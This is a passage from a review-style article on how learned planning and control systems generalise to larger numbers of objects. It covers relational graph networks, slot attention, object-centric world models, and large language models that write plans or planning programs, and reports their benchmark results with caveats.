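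Including every triangle makes the network more expressive in theory, but it did worse than R-GNN[1] in four of the five domains. The researchers suggest that useful connections are easier to learn when there are fewer to choose from. In Gripper, which doesn't require the extra expressive power, R-GNN[1] solved only 61% of the problems, while the ordinary network solved them all. The researchers suspect that the many extra messages slowed training so much that it didn't finish within the 12-hour limit.

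The researchers also tested the Edge Transformer, which has the expressive power of C₃ but combines messages by attention. It solved one of the 20 Grid problems and none of the Logistics problems. The version with every triangle, which uses a smooth maximum instead, did better in all but one of the domains they could compare. They attribute this to attention weights changing with the number of objects, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

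The choice of predicates can create the problem. C₂ is enough to describe a route around obstacles if each grid cell is an object, but not if the objects are rows and columns and a cell is a pair of them. In a test with such coordinates, the ordinary network solved only 60% of grids slightly larger than those in training, while R-GNN[1] solved all of them. A designer who knows which relation is missing can add it as a predicate, as in the Logistics experiment in the previous section, and avoid storing pairs.

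### Looking several moves ahead

Aichmüller and colleagues reduce what the network has to compute by adding a short search, called IW(1), before each decision. The search explores outwards from the current state and keeps a new state only if it makes some ground atom true for the first time in the search. The network then scores the states that remain, and the agent carries out all the moves needed to reach the best one. In a domain where a truck delivers packages one at a time, n packages take exactly 2n decisions, one to collect each package and one to deliver it, regardless of the distances. Because the search finds the route, the network doesn't need enough rounds to compute it.

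IW(1) becomes slow when there are many atoms. With 488 blocks, there are 237,656 possible atoms of the form on(x,y). The researchers therefore introduced Abstracted IW(1), which replaces all but one of an atom's arguments with their types. It treats on(a,b) as new if either on(a, some block) or on(some block, b) is new. This leaves 976 combinations to check for "on", not counting atoms mentioned in the goal, which it doesn't abstract. However, the search may now discard a state that the agent needs.

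Their compact encoding describes each future state by the atoms that change, so a model can score all these states together. Models that had run out of memory on a 24 GB graphics processor could now train with 4 GB. The next table shows coverage on 100 test problems from each of three domains that need more than C₂. The problems were up to 13 times as large as the largest in training.

| Domain | Compact encoding, one move at a time | Lookahead, states encoded separately | Lookahead with compact encoding |
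|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 70% | 0% | 97% |
| Satellite | 54% | 26% | 100% |

Lookahead was enough in Grid, but Logistics and Satellite also needed the compact encoding. This is perhaps because the encoding lets the network compare future states during message passing instead of only at the end.

The full system solved 74% of the 900 problems in the 2023 planning competition, compared with 65% for the planner LAMA and 58% for a policy that chose single moves. In blocks world, it trained on problems with at most 20 blocks and solved all 90 competition problems, the largest of which had 488 blocks. The 74% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested five saved versions of each model and reported the best result.

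### Problems with no small policy

Mao and colleagues asked how large a network has to be to represent a policy, leaving aside whether training would find it. They measured size by depth (the number of layers) and breadth (the largest number of objects that one vector can describe together). The required breadth depends on how many earlier conditions a solver must keep true while it works on the next one. If that number is k and no predicate has more than β arguments, a breadth of (k + 1)β is enough.

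They analysed six standard domains with goals of a single atom:

- In Gripper, both depth and breadth can stay fixed. The robot can move directly between any two rooms, so it never has to plan a route.
- In the blocks world, Logistics, Rovers and Elevator, breadth can stay fixed, but depth generally has to grow with the number of objects unless an added predicate provides a shortcut.
- In Sokoban, neither can stay fixed. When several boxes block the way, no simple rule determines which to move first.

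They also tested a task that needs a fixed number of layers. The agent had to select three matching objects, one of each type, so its first choice had to take the other two into account. A two-layer network trained on 10 objects succeeded every time with 10, 30 and 50 objects. A one-layer network succeeded in 20% of attempts with 10 objects and in none with 50.

For some problems, computational complexity gives a reason to doubt that any small policy exists. Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, so an algorithm that could always do it in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time solutions to thousands of other problems that seem intractable. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. A relational network chooses each move in polynomial time, and a shortest plan has at most two moves per block, so a network that always chose the best move would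 be such an algorithm.

This argument doesn't rule out good policies that sometimes take a longer route, such as putting every block on the table before building the goal arrangement. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can miss such policies because it optimises for the shortest plans, and the best moves in small instances may follow no simple rule that extends to large ones. Hardness results also concern the worst case, and the researchers' blocks-world policies in the previous section wasted almost no moves.

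Sokoban is harder because even deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a policy that always avoided such pushes would have to foresee the consequences of each one it made. Mao and colleagues expect similar difficulties wherever free space or carrying capacity is limited.

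A planner that searches at test time can try a sequence of moves, back up from a dead end and spend longer on difficult problems. Of the competition's 90 Sokoban problems, LAMA solved 44, two systems that combine learned guidance with search solved 38 and 32, and Aichmüller and colleagues' policy solved 13. The policy's lookahead is a limited search, but the agent never backtracks after a jump. Search also has limits. LAMA solved none of the 30 problems in the hardest third, and none of the other methods is known to have solved them.

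A system's failure in a domain doesn't prove that the domain has no good policy. Aichmüller and colleagues' system solved none of the Floortile problems, but Müller and colleagues' policy, which learned from a planner's examples, solved 38%. Aichmüller and colleagues blame their result on training, because failed attempts rarely taught the agent how to avoid dead ends.

A policy can also fail because there are too many possible actions. In Childsnack, where the agent makes and serves sandwiches, the largest competition problem has 47 million legal actions in its first state. Listing them takes about ten minutes, before the network has scored any. Aichmüller and colleagues expect that further progress will require networks that build an action one part at a time.

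### Situations missing from small instances

A network can fit every small training example and still fail on larger graphs. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes a 2021 proof of this by Yehudai and colleagues, which uses local patterns that describe what a node can observe within a given number of rounds. If larger graphs contain new patterns, training doesn't determine what the network does with them. In experiments, gradient descent tended to find networks that had no training error but failed on larger graphs.

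Whether new patterns appear depends on the domain. In the blocks world, a block touches at most one block above and one below, however many blocks there are. In Gripper, a room may be linked to 9 balls in training and 50 in testing. If the network adds up the messages from all the balls, the room's vector can take values that never occurred in training.

Researchers don't yet know which properties of a graph best predict whether a network will transfer to larger sizes. The same 2026 paper cites work on biological graphs that links errors on graphs two to ten times as large to differences in features such as average cycle length. But nobody has established this explanation for other kinds of graphs.

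Adding a few larger examples to the training set may help. In *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026), training error stayed near zero while the difference between training and test sizes affected test error, so poor optimisation wasn't the cause. The researchers then estimated how connections form in each class of graphs and used this to generate graphs that were on average twice as large. Adding 1% of these to the training set consistently reduced test error when the size difference was greatest.

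Training only on large graphs is not necessarily better. In *Going with the Flow* (2025), networks learned to estimate Banzhaf values, which measure each participant's influence in a cooperative game. Every network did best on graphs like those in its training set, but networks trained on small graphs did better on large graphs than networks trained on large graphs did on small ones.

In planning, larger training problems are easy to generate but may be hard to label. Müller and colleagues had to discard every training problem that their optimal planner couldn't solve within its time and memory limits.

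## Where do the objects and relations come from?

Most of the systems described so far received their objects and relations from a person or a simulator, but an agent with a camera receives only pixels. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and no single number represents a block or a relation such as on(a,b). Before the agent can use relational rules or networks, it has to divide the image into objects and work out how they are related.

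### How slot attention finds objects

Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention in 2020, and many later systems build on it. It produces an object-centric representation, a set of vectors called slots, each meant to describe one object.

1. A vision network divides the image into patches and computes a feature vector for each patch.
2. The program creates a chosen number of slots, usually with random starting values.
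3. It scores how well each patch matches each slot, and converts each patch's scores into weights that add up to 1 across the slots.
4. It updates each slot using the weighted average of the patches.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, typically three or four times.
6. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct the image or the patch features from the slots, and gradient descent reduces the error.

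Suppose a patch of a red cube has scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three slots. Its weights are then about 84%, 11% and 4%. The first slot becomes more like the red patch, so it will probably match the cube's other patches better in the next round. A larger share of a patch for one slot leaves less for the others, which *When Attention Collapses* (2026) describes as competition between slots. In ordinary attention, the weights instead add up to 1 across the inputs, so several vectors can draw heavily on the same input. Competition works well when each patch belongs mostly to one object, but several slots can settle on the same strong signal when signals from different sources overlap.

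*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) gives an example in which 196 patches of a robot's camera image are grouped into seven slots. One slot covered 122 patches of the table, while smaller ones covered the cube, the goal marker and the robot's arm. The method doesn't need labels for these objects, but it also doesn't guarantee that each slot will match exactly one of them.

### When the number of slots is wrong

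Suppose an encoder has seven slots, and the table and the robot's arm take up two of them, leaving five for cubes. If there are eight cubes, some have to share a slot, and a policy that treats each slot as an object can't choose between cubes that share one. If there are only two cubes, three slots are spare. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) explains that several slots may then describe parts of the same object, because training penalises only reconstruction errors. The policy may therefore treat two halves of one cube as separate cubes.

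Adding many spare slots can make results worse. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) reports that raising the number from 7 to 80 made results on everyday photographs much worse on every measure. In *CGSA* (2026), five slots captured only parts of the foreground in real images, while 25 often produced redundant vertical stripes. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026), the score for how well the slots' regions matched the real objects fell from 39.9 to 20.3 when the number of slots rose from 7 to 35, where 100 is a perfect match.

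One remedy is to delete unused slots. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) removes slots with almost no attention on any part of the image, so the amount of later computation depends on the number of objects present. But before they are removed, the spare slots may already have taken patches from the others. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025) therefore removes redundant slots and runs the competition again with the rest. The slot curriculum instead begins training with a few slots and adds more where the reconstruction is poor.

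These methods mainly address the problem of having more slots than objects. Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, point out that merging similar slots can't help when there are more objects than slots. Other methods select a variable number of slots for each image from a large pool, but they often favour prominent objects over fine details. Ouyang and colleagues select slots by quality and report better results on complex scenes than methods with a fixed number of slots.

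An engineer can often run a trained encoder with more slots than it had in training, because all the slots share the same weights, but still has to know roughly how many objects to expect.

### Agents that plan with slots

A world model is a network that predicts the next state and reward, so an agent can try out actions in simulation. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents FIOC-WM, which also learns which objects affect each other. It separates each object's description into a constant part c, such as colour, and a changing part d, such as position and velocity. For each pair of objects, a network estimates whether they are interacting at that moment. Leaving out random effects, the model predicts

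next dᵢ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, action) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

where the sum covers only the objects j that are interacting with object i. If nothing touches a cube, the first term is enough. If another cube hits it, the second term adds the effect of the collision.

The agent also uses interactions as subgoals. To put a kettle on a stove, it first tries to bring its arm into contact with the kettle, then the kettle into contact with the stove.

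FIOC-WM was trained on a simulated robot task with three objects, then tested with six and eight, with its world model unchanged. The table compares its success rates with those of EIT, which Haramati and colleagues built to push cubes using camera images, and of two agents that do not represent objects separately.

| Agent | Represents objects separately | 3 objects (training) | 6 objects | 8 objects |
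|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIOC-WM | Yes | 93% | 81% | 70% |
| EIT | Yes | 94% | 77% | 62% |
| TD-MPC2 | No | 97% | 62% | 53% |
| DreamerV3 | No | 96% | 54% | 44% |

All four agents had learned the training task, so the differences with more objects are informative about generalisation. The two agents that don't represent objects separately did slightly better in training, but their success rate fell by about half with eight objects. FIOC-WM's lead over EIT is less certain, because the paper does not report variation between runs for this test.

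FIOC-WM also had the advantages of a pretrained vision network and a world model trained on episodes generated by already trained DreamerV3 policies. When DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were also given pretrained image features, they still did somewhat worse than FIOC-WM on three other tasks, but this check didn't vary the number of objects. The paper sets the number of slots to the number of objects plus two, so the system didn't have to infer how many objects there were.

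Learning the interactions improved performance on a household task, where success fell from 81% to 63% when the model assumed that every object affected every other. But the interactions became harder to identify as objects were added. In a simple world of moving shapes, the error in the learned interaction graph rose from 0.09 with three objects to 0.27 with nine, where 0 is a perfect match. The models had trained with these numbers of objects, so the increase isn't a failure of zero-shot generalisation.

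*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) combines slots with a tree search. Its agent, ObjectZero, simulates possible sequences of actions and uses more computation on the promising ones. A graph network predicts how each action will change the slots, and other graph networks predict the reward, the value and the best action. The number of slots equals the largest number of objects that can appear.

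The closest comparison to ObjectZero is EfficientZeroV2, which uses the same kind of search without slots. The two agents did about equally well at touching a target while avoiding other objects, and at lifting a block. ObjectZero did better than several other agents with slots. Vakhitov and colleagues did not test ObjectZero with more objects than it saw in training.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, which has five slots and a separate vector for the static background. Its average return on eight navigation tasks was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3 and 8.4 for TWM, the slotless model on which STICA is based. In a task that required pushing an object to a goal, STICA succeeded in 33% of attempts, DreamerV3 in 16% and TWM in 8%. Some tasks had more objects than others, but the researchers didn't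 train an agent on one number of objects and test it on another.

The number of visible objects changes as STICA's agent moves. When fewer than five are visible, a spare slot may represent the horizon. The policy learns to give such slots little weight, so they do less harm.

Slots alone explain little of STICA's advantage. Adding a slot-based world model to TWM improved it only slightly. The gains were larger when the policy and value networks also processed the slots separately, and when they learned which slots were relevant. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), planning success rose with slot quality and levelled off once quality was high. However, one model without slots was about as robust in unfamiliar conditions as those with slots.

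### What counts as an object?

We can describe a chair as one object, as a back, seat and legs, or as many small surfaces and edges. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues use this example to explain that learning to reconstruct images doesn't determine the right level of detail, because all these descriptions can reproduce the same picture.

The choice of what counts as an object changes the size of the problem. If each chair has a back, a seat and four legs, a room with ten chairs contains either ten objects or sixty. A robot clearing the room needs to represent whole chairs, but one replacing a broken leg needs to represent the parts. An encoder that has learned to separate objects at one level may be unsuitable for a task that needs the other, even if its slots match the objects' outlines perfectly.

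Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built two encoders that represent both objects and their parts. One finds seven objects and divides each into four parts, while the other finds 32 parts and groups them into seven objects. They then trained a language model to answer questions about photographs using the slots. It answered 47.5% correctly with seven ordinary slots, 48.1% with 35 ordinary slots, and 48.6% with the 28 part slots from the first encoder. The regions from the 35 ordinary slots matched the real objects much less well than those from the seven. The differences in accuracy are small, but they show that the slots that outline objects best don't necessarily give the most useful representation.

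The two encoders also found only 2.2% and 1.7% of the parts that people had marked. When they found both a part and its object, they linked the two correctly more than 96% of the time. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest that still images provide too little information to show what belongs together, and that motion, touch, language and feedback from a task could help.

### Choosing useful relations

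An agent that knows the objects still has to decide which of their many relations matter. *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (Puebla and Doumas, 2022) studied this in three Atari games. Its agent builds a regression tree for each action, using a method that Driessens and colleagues developed for relational reinforcement learning.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The agent considers the paddle's horizontal and vertical positions relative to the ball, and the direction the ball is moving. Each tree starts with one average Q-value. As the agent plays, it records separate Q-values for when the paddle is to the left of the ball, level with it or to the right. After at least 100,000 examples, the program can add this relation to the tree if a statistical test shows that separating the cases makes the Q-values much less variable.

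The best agent learned to follow the ball, moving the paddle left when it was to the right of the ball and right when it was to the left. Eight of ten runs averaged more than 50 points. Only three did when each test was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the paddle was to the right of the ball.

Demon Attack is a harder test because it has many moving enemies. A table of all combinations of relations would need about 825 billion rows. The best agent used only its horizontal position relative to the enemy's missile, and learned to avoid the missile while shooting. All runs did better than random play.

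However, the method can't undo a bad choice. In Pong, the worst run began two of its trees with the ball's vertical direction and never recovered, while the best run used the paddle's vertical position relative to the ball. The statistical test also needs similar numbers of examples for each relation, so it could miss one that is rare but very important.

These agents didn't learn to handle more objects. Their rules refer to a particular player, ball or missile and contain no variables. Puebla and Doumas suggest that people first learn such specific rules and later generalise them by analogy, but their program doesn't do this. The researchers supplied the list of possible relations and a vision program that recognised objects by colour and shape.

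### Learning what a relation means

The same word can refer to different relations in different games. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the rule "go right if the player is left of a ladder" is useful only if the player and the ladder are on the same platform. In Skiing, the player needs to know whether a gate is to the left or right before reaching it. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns these meanings from experience.

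For each relation, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. The same network evaluates every pair of objects. Logical rules then use these values to choose actions.

Reward alone may not give a relation its intended meaning. The system could swap "left" and "right", for example. Shindo and colleagues therefore have a large language model write a simple definition of each relation as computer code. During training, GRAIL compares its own truth values with this definition at 49 × 49 positions and adds a penalty for disagreement. In the version that learned fastest, the weight of this penalty at step t of T was

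c × (1 − t/T)

With c = 0.3, the weight falls from 0.3 at the start to 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. The definition guides early learning, and the reward can then adjust it.

GRAIL still needs a lot of prior knowledge. It receives the names of the relations and a set of rules, also written by a language model. It reads the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of finding them in the image. It first learns the relations in a simplified game without enemies, where it earns rewards only for major goals.

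The following table gives average scores in these simplified games. The language model for both GRAIL and the unadjusted definitions was Claude.

| Source of the relations' meanings | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GRAIL | 3,625 | 981 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Language model's definitions, unadjusted | 910 | 559 |

GRAIL almost matched the experts' definitions in both games. In Kangaroo, it needed both the language model's guidance and the reward, but in Seaquest the reward alone was nearly enough.

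GRAIL's results in the full games were mixed. In Kangaroo, it had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the main goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with the experts' definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with the experts' definitions had the highest return but never met the goal of rescuing all six divers. Only GRAIL did, about once per episode with definitions from GPT-4o.

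Some learned meanings were wrong. In Kangaroo, "left of ladder" could be true near a ladder on another platform, and "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, where the reward was highest. These errors typically appeared when the penalty for disagreement was too weak. Shindo and colleagues didn't test the policies with more ladders or divers than in training.

### How perception errors add up

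Small errors add up over many objects, as they did in the sums of handwritten digits. If an agent detects each object correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it detects all n objects in a scene correctly with probability 0.98ⁿ.

| Objects | Average number of errors | Whole scene correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 36% |

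A policy can work well without a perfect description of the scene. If the next move depends on only two particular objects, the agent has the relevant information 96% of the time, however many other objects there are. Errors also do less harm when the agent looks again after each move and can correct its mistakes. An agent unstacking blocks can overlook one clear block, move another and find the first one later.

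But even this policy becomes fragile if the agent has to find one relevant object among many. Suppose 50 blocks form a single tower, so only the top block is clear, and detection errors make on average about one of the other 49 look clear too. The agent will then often try to move the wrong block. If the 50 blocks are spread across the table, nearly all of them are clear, so the same error rate matters much less.

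Policies that depend on every object are the most vulnerable to perception errors. An agent that stops when all 50 blocks are in place may continue if it wrongly sees one as misplaced. A rule that uses "above" can fail if the agent doesn't detect that one block in the tower rests on another. A long plan based on a single image may depend on every object in the image, and in a game such as Box-World or Sokoban, one mistaken move can make the problem unsolvable.

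Taking several images can help if the errors are independent. If the agent takes three and accepts the majority result for each object, the chance of getting all 50 right rises from 36% to about 94%. But two cubes that share a slot in one image may well share one in the next, especially when the encoder starts from the previous slots to keep track of objects. Crowding may also make each object harder to detect. If the probability of getting each object right falls from 0.98 to 0.95, the chance of getting all 50 right from one image is only 8%.

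## When do networks without built-in relations do as well or better?

A system that first divides an image into objects can miss one or merge two. A network that maps pixels or text directly to actions skips that step, and nobody has to choose its predicates. These networks have improved quickly, especially on planning problems written as text. Whether they match relational systems depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

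### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both systems should receive the same information, unlike the agents in the lava game with portals.

The networks being compared should also learn from the same data, including any pretraining data. A network pretrained on billions of words starts with knowledge that a small graph network has to learn from a few hundred training problems.

Computation matters both in training and when the system runs. Running a system for a minute on one processor core is not comparable to running a large language model for a minute on a cluster of graphics processors.

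Researchers can easily neglect to tune the methods they compare against, because they naturally spend more effort on their own. Mambelli and colleagues, however, searched at length for a better attention agent.

Finally, both systems have to master the training sizes. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

### Why the boundary is blurred

A transformer that reads a planning problem as text has no built-in representation of blocks or the relations between them. But it applies the same weights to every token (a word or word fragment), and attention compares the tokens in pairs. It therefore has part of the relational bias, although its input doesn't mark which tokens stand for objects.

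An R-GNN starts every block with the same vector, whereas a transformer learns a separate vector for each token. Suppose each block's name is one token, and the transformer has trained only on problems with blocks b1 to b7. If b12 appears in a test problem, its vector still has its initial value, like a spare input in a flat network. Unlike an R-GNN, a text model also usually receives each token's position, so shuffling the list of facts changes its input even though the state is the same.

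Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, argue that plain transformers fail to generalise from easy planning problems to hard ones because the names in a problem are arbitrary. As with the reordered planets, the network has to learn that every relabelled version is the same problem. They keep the transformer but add a training objective that encourages similar internal vectors for equivalent versions. Some of the relational bias then comes from the training instead of the architecture.

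### Object slots and dense image features

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, made an unusually careful comparison of image encoders with and without object slots. They took the dense features of two pretrained vision networks and computed slots from those same features. For one of these networks, DINOv2, the dense version describes an image with 256 vectors and the slot version with seven. A transformer then answered questions about the image using one description or the other.

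Each image showed three to six objects, each with a combination of properties such as shape, size and material. The researchers reserved 20% of the combinations for testing. For example, a network might learn about red cubes and blue spheres, then have to answer questions about blue cubes. In the CLEVRTex image collection, the easy training set used 80% of all combinations, the medium one 40% and the hard one 20%. The table shows accuracy on the reserved combinations.

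| Question-answering network | Image description | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Dense | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 layers | Slots | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| 5 layers | Dense | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| 5 layers | Slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

Slots did better than dense features throughout when the question-answering network was small. With the larger network, dense features did better on the easy set, and the two did equally well on the hard set. The general pattern was similar in the other two image collections, though the differences were mostly smaller.

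The result also depended on data and computation. On one dataset, dense features with the larger network matched the slots only when trained on all 40,000 images. On the easy set of another dataset, they needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best score, and with three times as much they finished 3.5 percentage points ahead.

Using fewer vectors does not by itself explain the slots' advantage, because compressing the dense features to seven vectors with an attention layer usually lowered accuracy. Some of the slots' apparent efficiency may come from the slot encoders' extra training on each image collection, which the dense encoders did not have. The comparison of computation also covers only the question-answering network.

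Even a network that received the true properties of every object struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on the hard CLEVRTex set, although it got nearly everything right after training on the easy one.

This test covered question answering on new combinations of properties. It involved no reinforcement learning, and the number of objects had the same range in training and testing. The robot experiment with FIOC-WM, where adding objects hurt the agents without slots most, is better evidence about larger numbers of objects.

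### Learning to plan from tokens

PlanGPT, which Rossetti and colleagues presented in 2024, treats planning as text prediction. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026) describes it as a language model similar to GPT-2 and built from scratch. It reads a planning problem and outputs a sequence of actions.

PlanGPT doesn't keep an explicit record of the state as it generates a plan. For example, whether the fifth action can legally put a on b depends on the effects of the first four, which the model has to infer from their text. In a long plan, its predictions can diverge from the real state.

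Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, predict the next state instead of the next action:

1. The program turns the current state and the goal into a graph, runs two rounds of colour refinement and counts the nodes of each colour. The list of counts has the same length for any number of objects.
2. A small learned model predicts what the counts should be after the next step of a good plan.
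3. The program uses the domain's true action rules to list every legal next state.
4. It chooses the legal state whose counts are closest to the prediction.

The next table shows coverage on problems larger than those in training. The last two columns give the best version of each method in each domain, so their figures are somewhat optimistic.

| Domain | Training problems | Test problems | PlanGPT | Symmetry-aware transformer | Learned transition model |
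|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 9, with 4–7 blocks | 20, with 9–17 blocks | 0% | 13% | 50% |
| Gripper | 4, with 2–8 balls | 16, with 12–42 balls | 0% | 79% | 42% |
| Visitall | 207, with 1–16 cells | 219, with 24–121 cells | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| Logistics | 12, with 1–5 goals | 18, with 7–15 goals | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PlanGPT's scores of zero are weak evidence about how well it generalises to new sizes, because it also did poorly on new problems of familiar sizes. Gupta and colleagues took these scores from Fritzsche and colleagues, who trained PlanGPT on the same small sets. Nine problems are very few for a model with about 125 million parameters. Elsewhere, Gupta and colleagues write that PlanGPT had trained on thousands of problems. That would make its failure more serious, but it conflicts with their description of the experiment.

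In a more informative test, they trained the same learning algorithms on vectors with a fixed place for each object and enough places for the largest test problems. On those problems, the fixed-place version solved none in three domains and at most 16% in Visitall. The data and algorithms were the same, so the representation made the difference. However, the vectors also left out most of the relational structure, so the test doesn't separate the effect of names from the effect of missing relations.

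The successful method takes a graph of relations as input and relies on exact action rules as well as a neural network, so its lead over PlanGPT is evidence for adding structure to a small model trained on little data.

### Language models that write the plan

Large language models have far more training data, and their planning ability has improved quickly. In 2023, researchers found that these models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows that they now can.

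The test used 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Each model received the domain and the problem as text and had one attempt, without tools. The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. A separate program checked every plan. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of these planners.

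| Domain | Largest problems | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 477 blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 284 children | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 899 tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 470 passengers | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 29 rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 78 boxes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 474 spanners | 30 | 45 | 44 |
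| Transport | 49 vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 231 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings. Gemini still recognised four of the domains from their structure, including the blocks world and Sokoban, so training on similar problems may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names. It can evidently work with arbitrary labels, which is difficult for small transformers.

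Gemini's results are mixed compared with those of the relational policies that Aichmüller and colleagues trained. Their policy solved every blocks-world problem in the competition, while Gemini solved about three quarters of its own set. In Floortile, their policy solved none and Gemini solved more than half. In Sokoban, their policy solved about a seventh and Gemini solved a third. Gemini may have done better in these two domains because a language model can consider several continuations before it commits to a plan, while their policy can't go back after a bad move. The problems and computing budgets differed, so small differences in the results mean little.

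These totals combine small and large problems. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, increase the size step by step in the blocks world. In one series, there are between 4 and 220 towers of five to eight blocks, each containing one goal block. The planner has to uncover all the goal blocks and stack them in a given order. The base of the new tower is already on the table. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each goal block above the base takes two actions to stack, so

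shortest plan = 2 × (covering blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

With three goal blocks under 0, 2 and 3 other blocks, the shortest plan has 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro solved problems with more than 100 goal blocks, and its plans stayed close to the shortest possible length. LAMA solved problems with up to about 25, but the classical planners apparently had only 60 seconds per problem. With 30 minutes, LAMA solved 28 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 blocks-world problems.

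As the problems grew, Gemini began to fail on some while still solving others of similar size, and it solved about 58% of the series. A small chance of error at each step would produce this pattern. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.9995, independently of the other steps, completes 95% of 100-step plans but only 61% of 1,000-step plans.

This series is also unusually easy to break into independent parts. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the success rate stayed about the same, but valid plans were 25–35% longer than necessary.

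In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems of increasing complexity in the blocks world and all 48 in Gripper, taking about 102 seconds on average. The planner Fast Downward solved 13 and 7 respectively within a limit of 300 seconds. The researchers chose problems that would strain classical planners, which favours the language model. Because GPT-5.2 solved every problem, the test also doesn't show at what size it begins to fail.

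A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can do more computation on a larger problem. A graph network with a fixed number of message-passing rounds can't do this. Bohnet and colleagues found evidence in Gemini's reasoning that the model simulates moves one by one. The amount of reasoning is still limited, however. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its available reasoning tokens.

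### Language models that write a program

A language model can instead write one program for a whole domain. In Stein, Hodel and colleagues' *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), the model writes a strategy, tests it on small problems, corrects it and turns it into Python. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82% of test problems across 17 domains. New problems in a domain don't require the model again, and a correct program can solve problems of any size, given enough time and memory.

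Such a program is itself a rule over variables. In Spanner, the domain with the one-way corridor, a complete strategy is:

- Walk down the corridor and pick up every spanner on the way.
- For each loose nut N, take an unused spanner S and tighten N with S.

N and S stand for any nut and any spanner, so the strategy is the same for two nuts or two hundred. Fern and colleagues' rules for red blocks work in the same way, but Python is more expressive. Python programs can count, call themselves and search for routes, so the language model can define a relation such as "above" without a person supplying it. Because the finished program runs without a neural network, its success on large problems is evidence for lifted rules, even though a neural network wrote them.

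Some of these programs now come with proofs. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs for 13 domains in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. For 12 of them, it proved that the program solves every valid problem, whatever its size. This guarantee is stronger than Bonet and Geffner's, which ensures only that their rules eventually stop. But people had to specify which problems count as valid, for example by requiring at least as many spanners as nuts. They also supplied facts that remain true throughout a plan, and the model started from strategies developed in earlier work.

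Other researchers ask an LLM to write a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) wanted heuristics that always let an agent move to a state with a lower estimate, so that it never gets stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a heuristic for each domain, and a checker searched the small training problems for states where no move lowered the estimate. Whenever the checker found such a state, Gemini received it as a counterexample and tried again.

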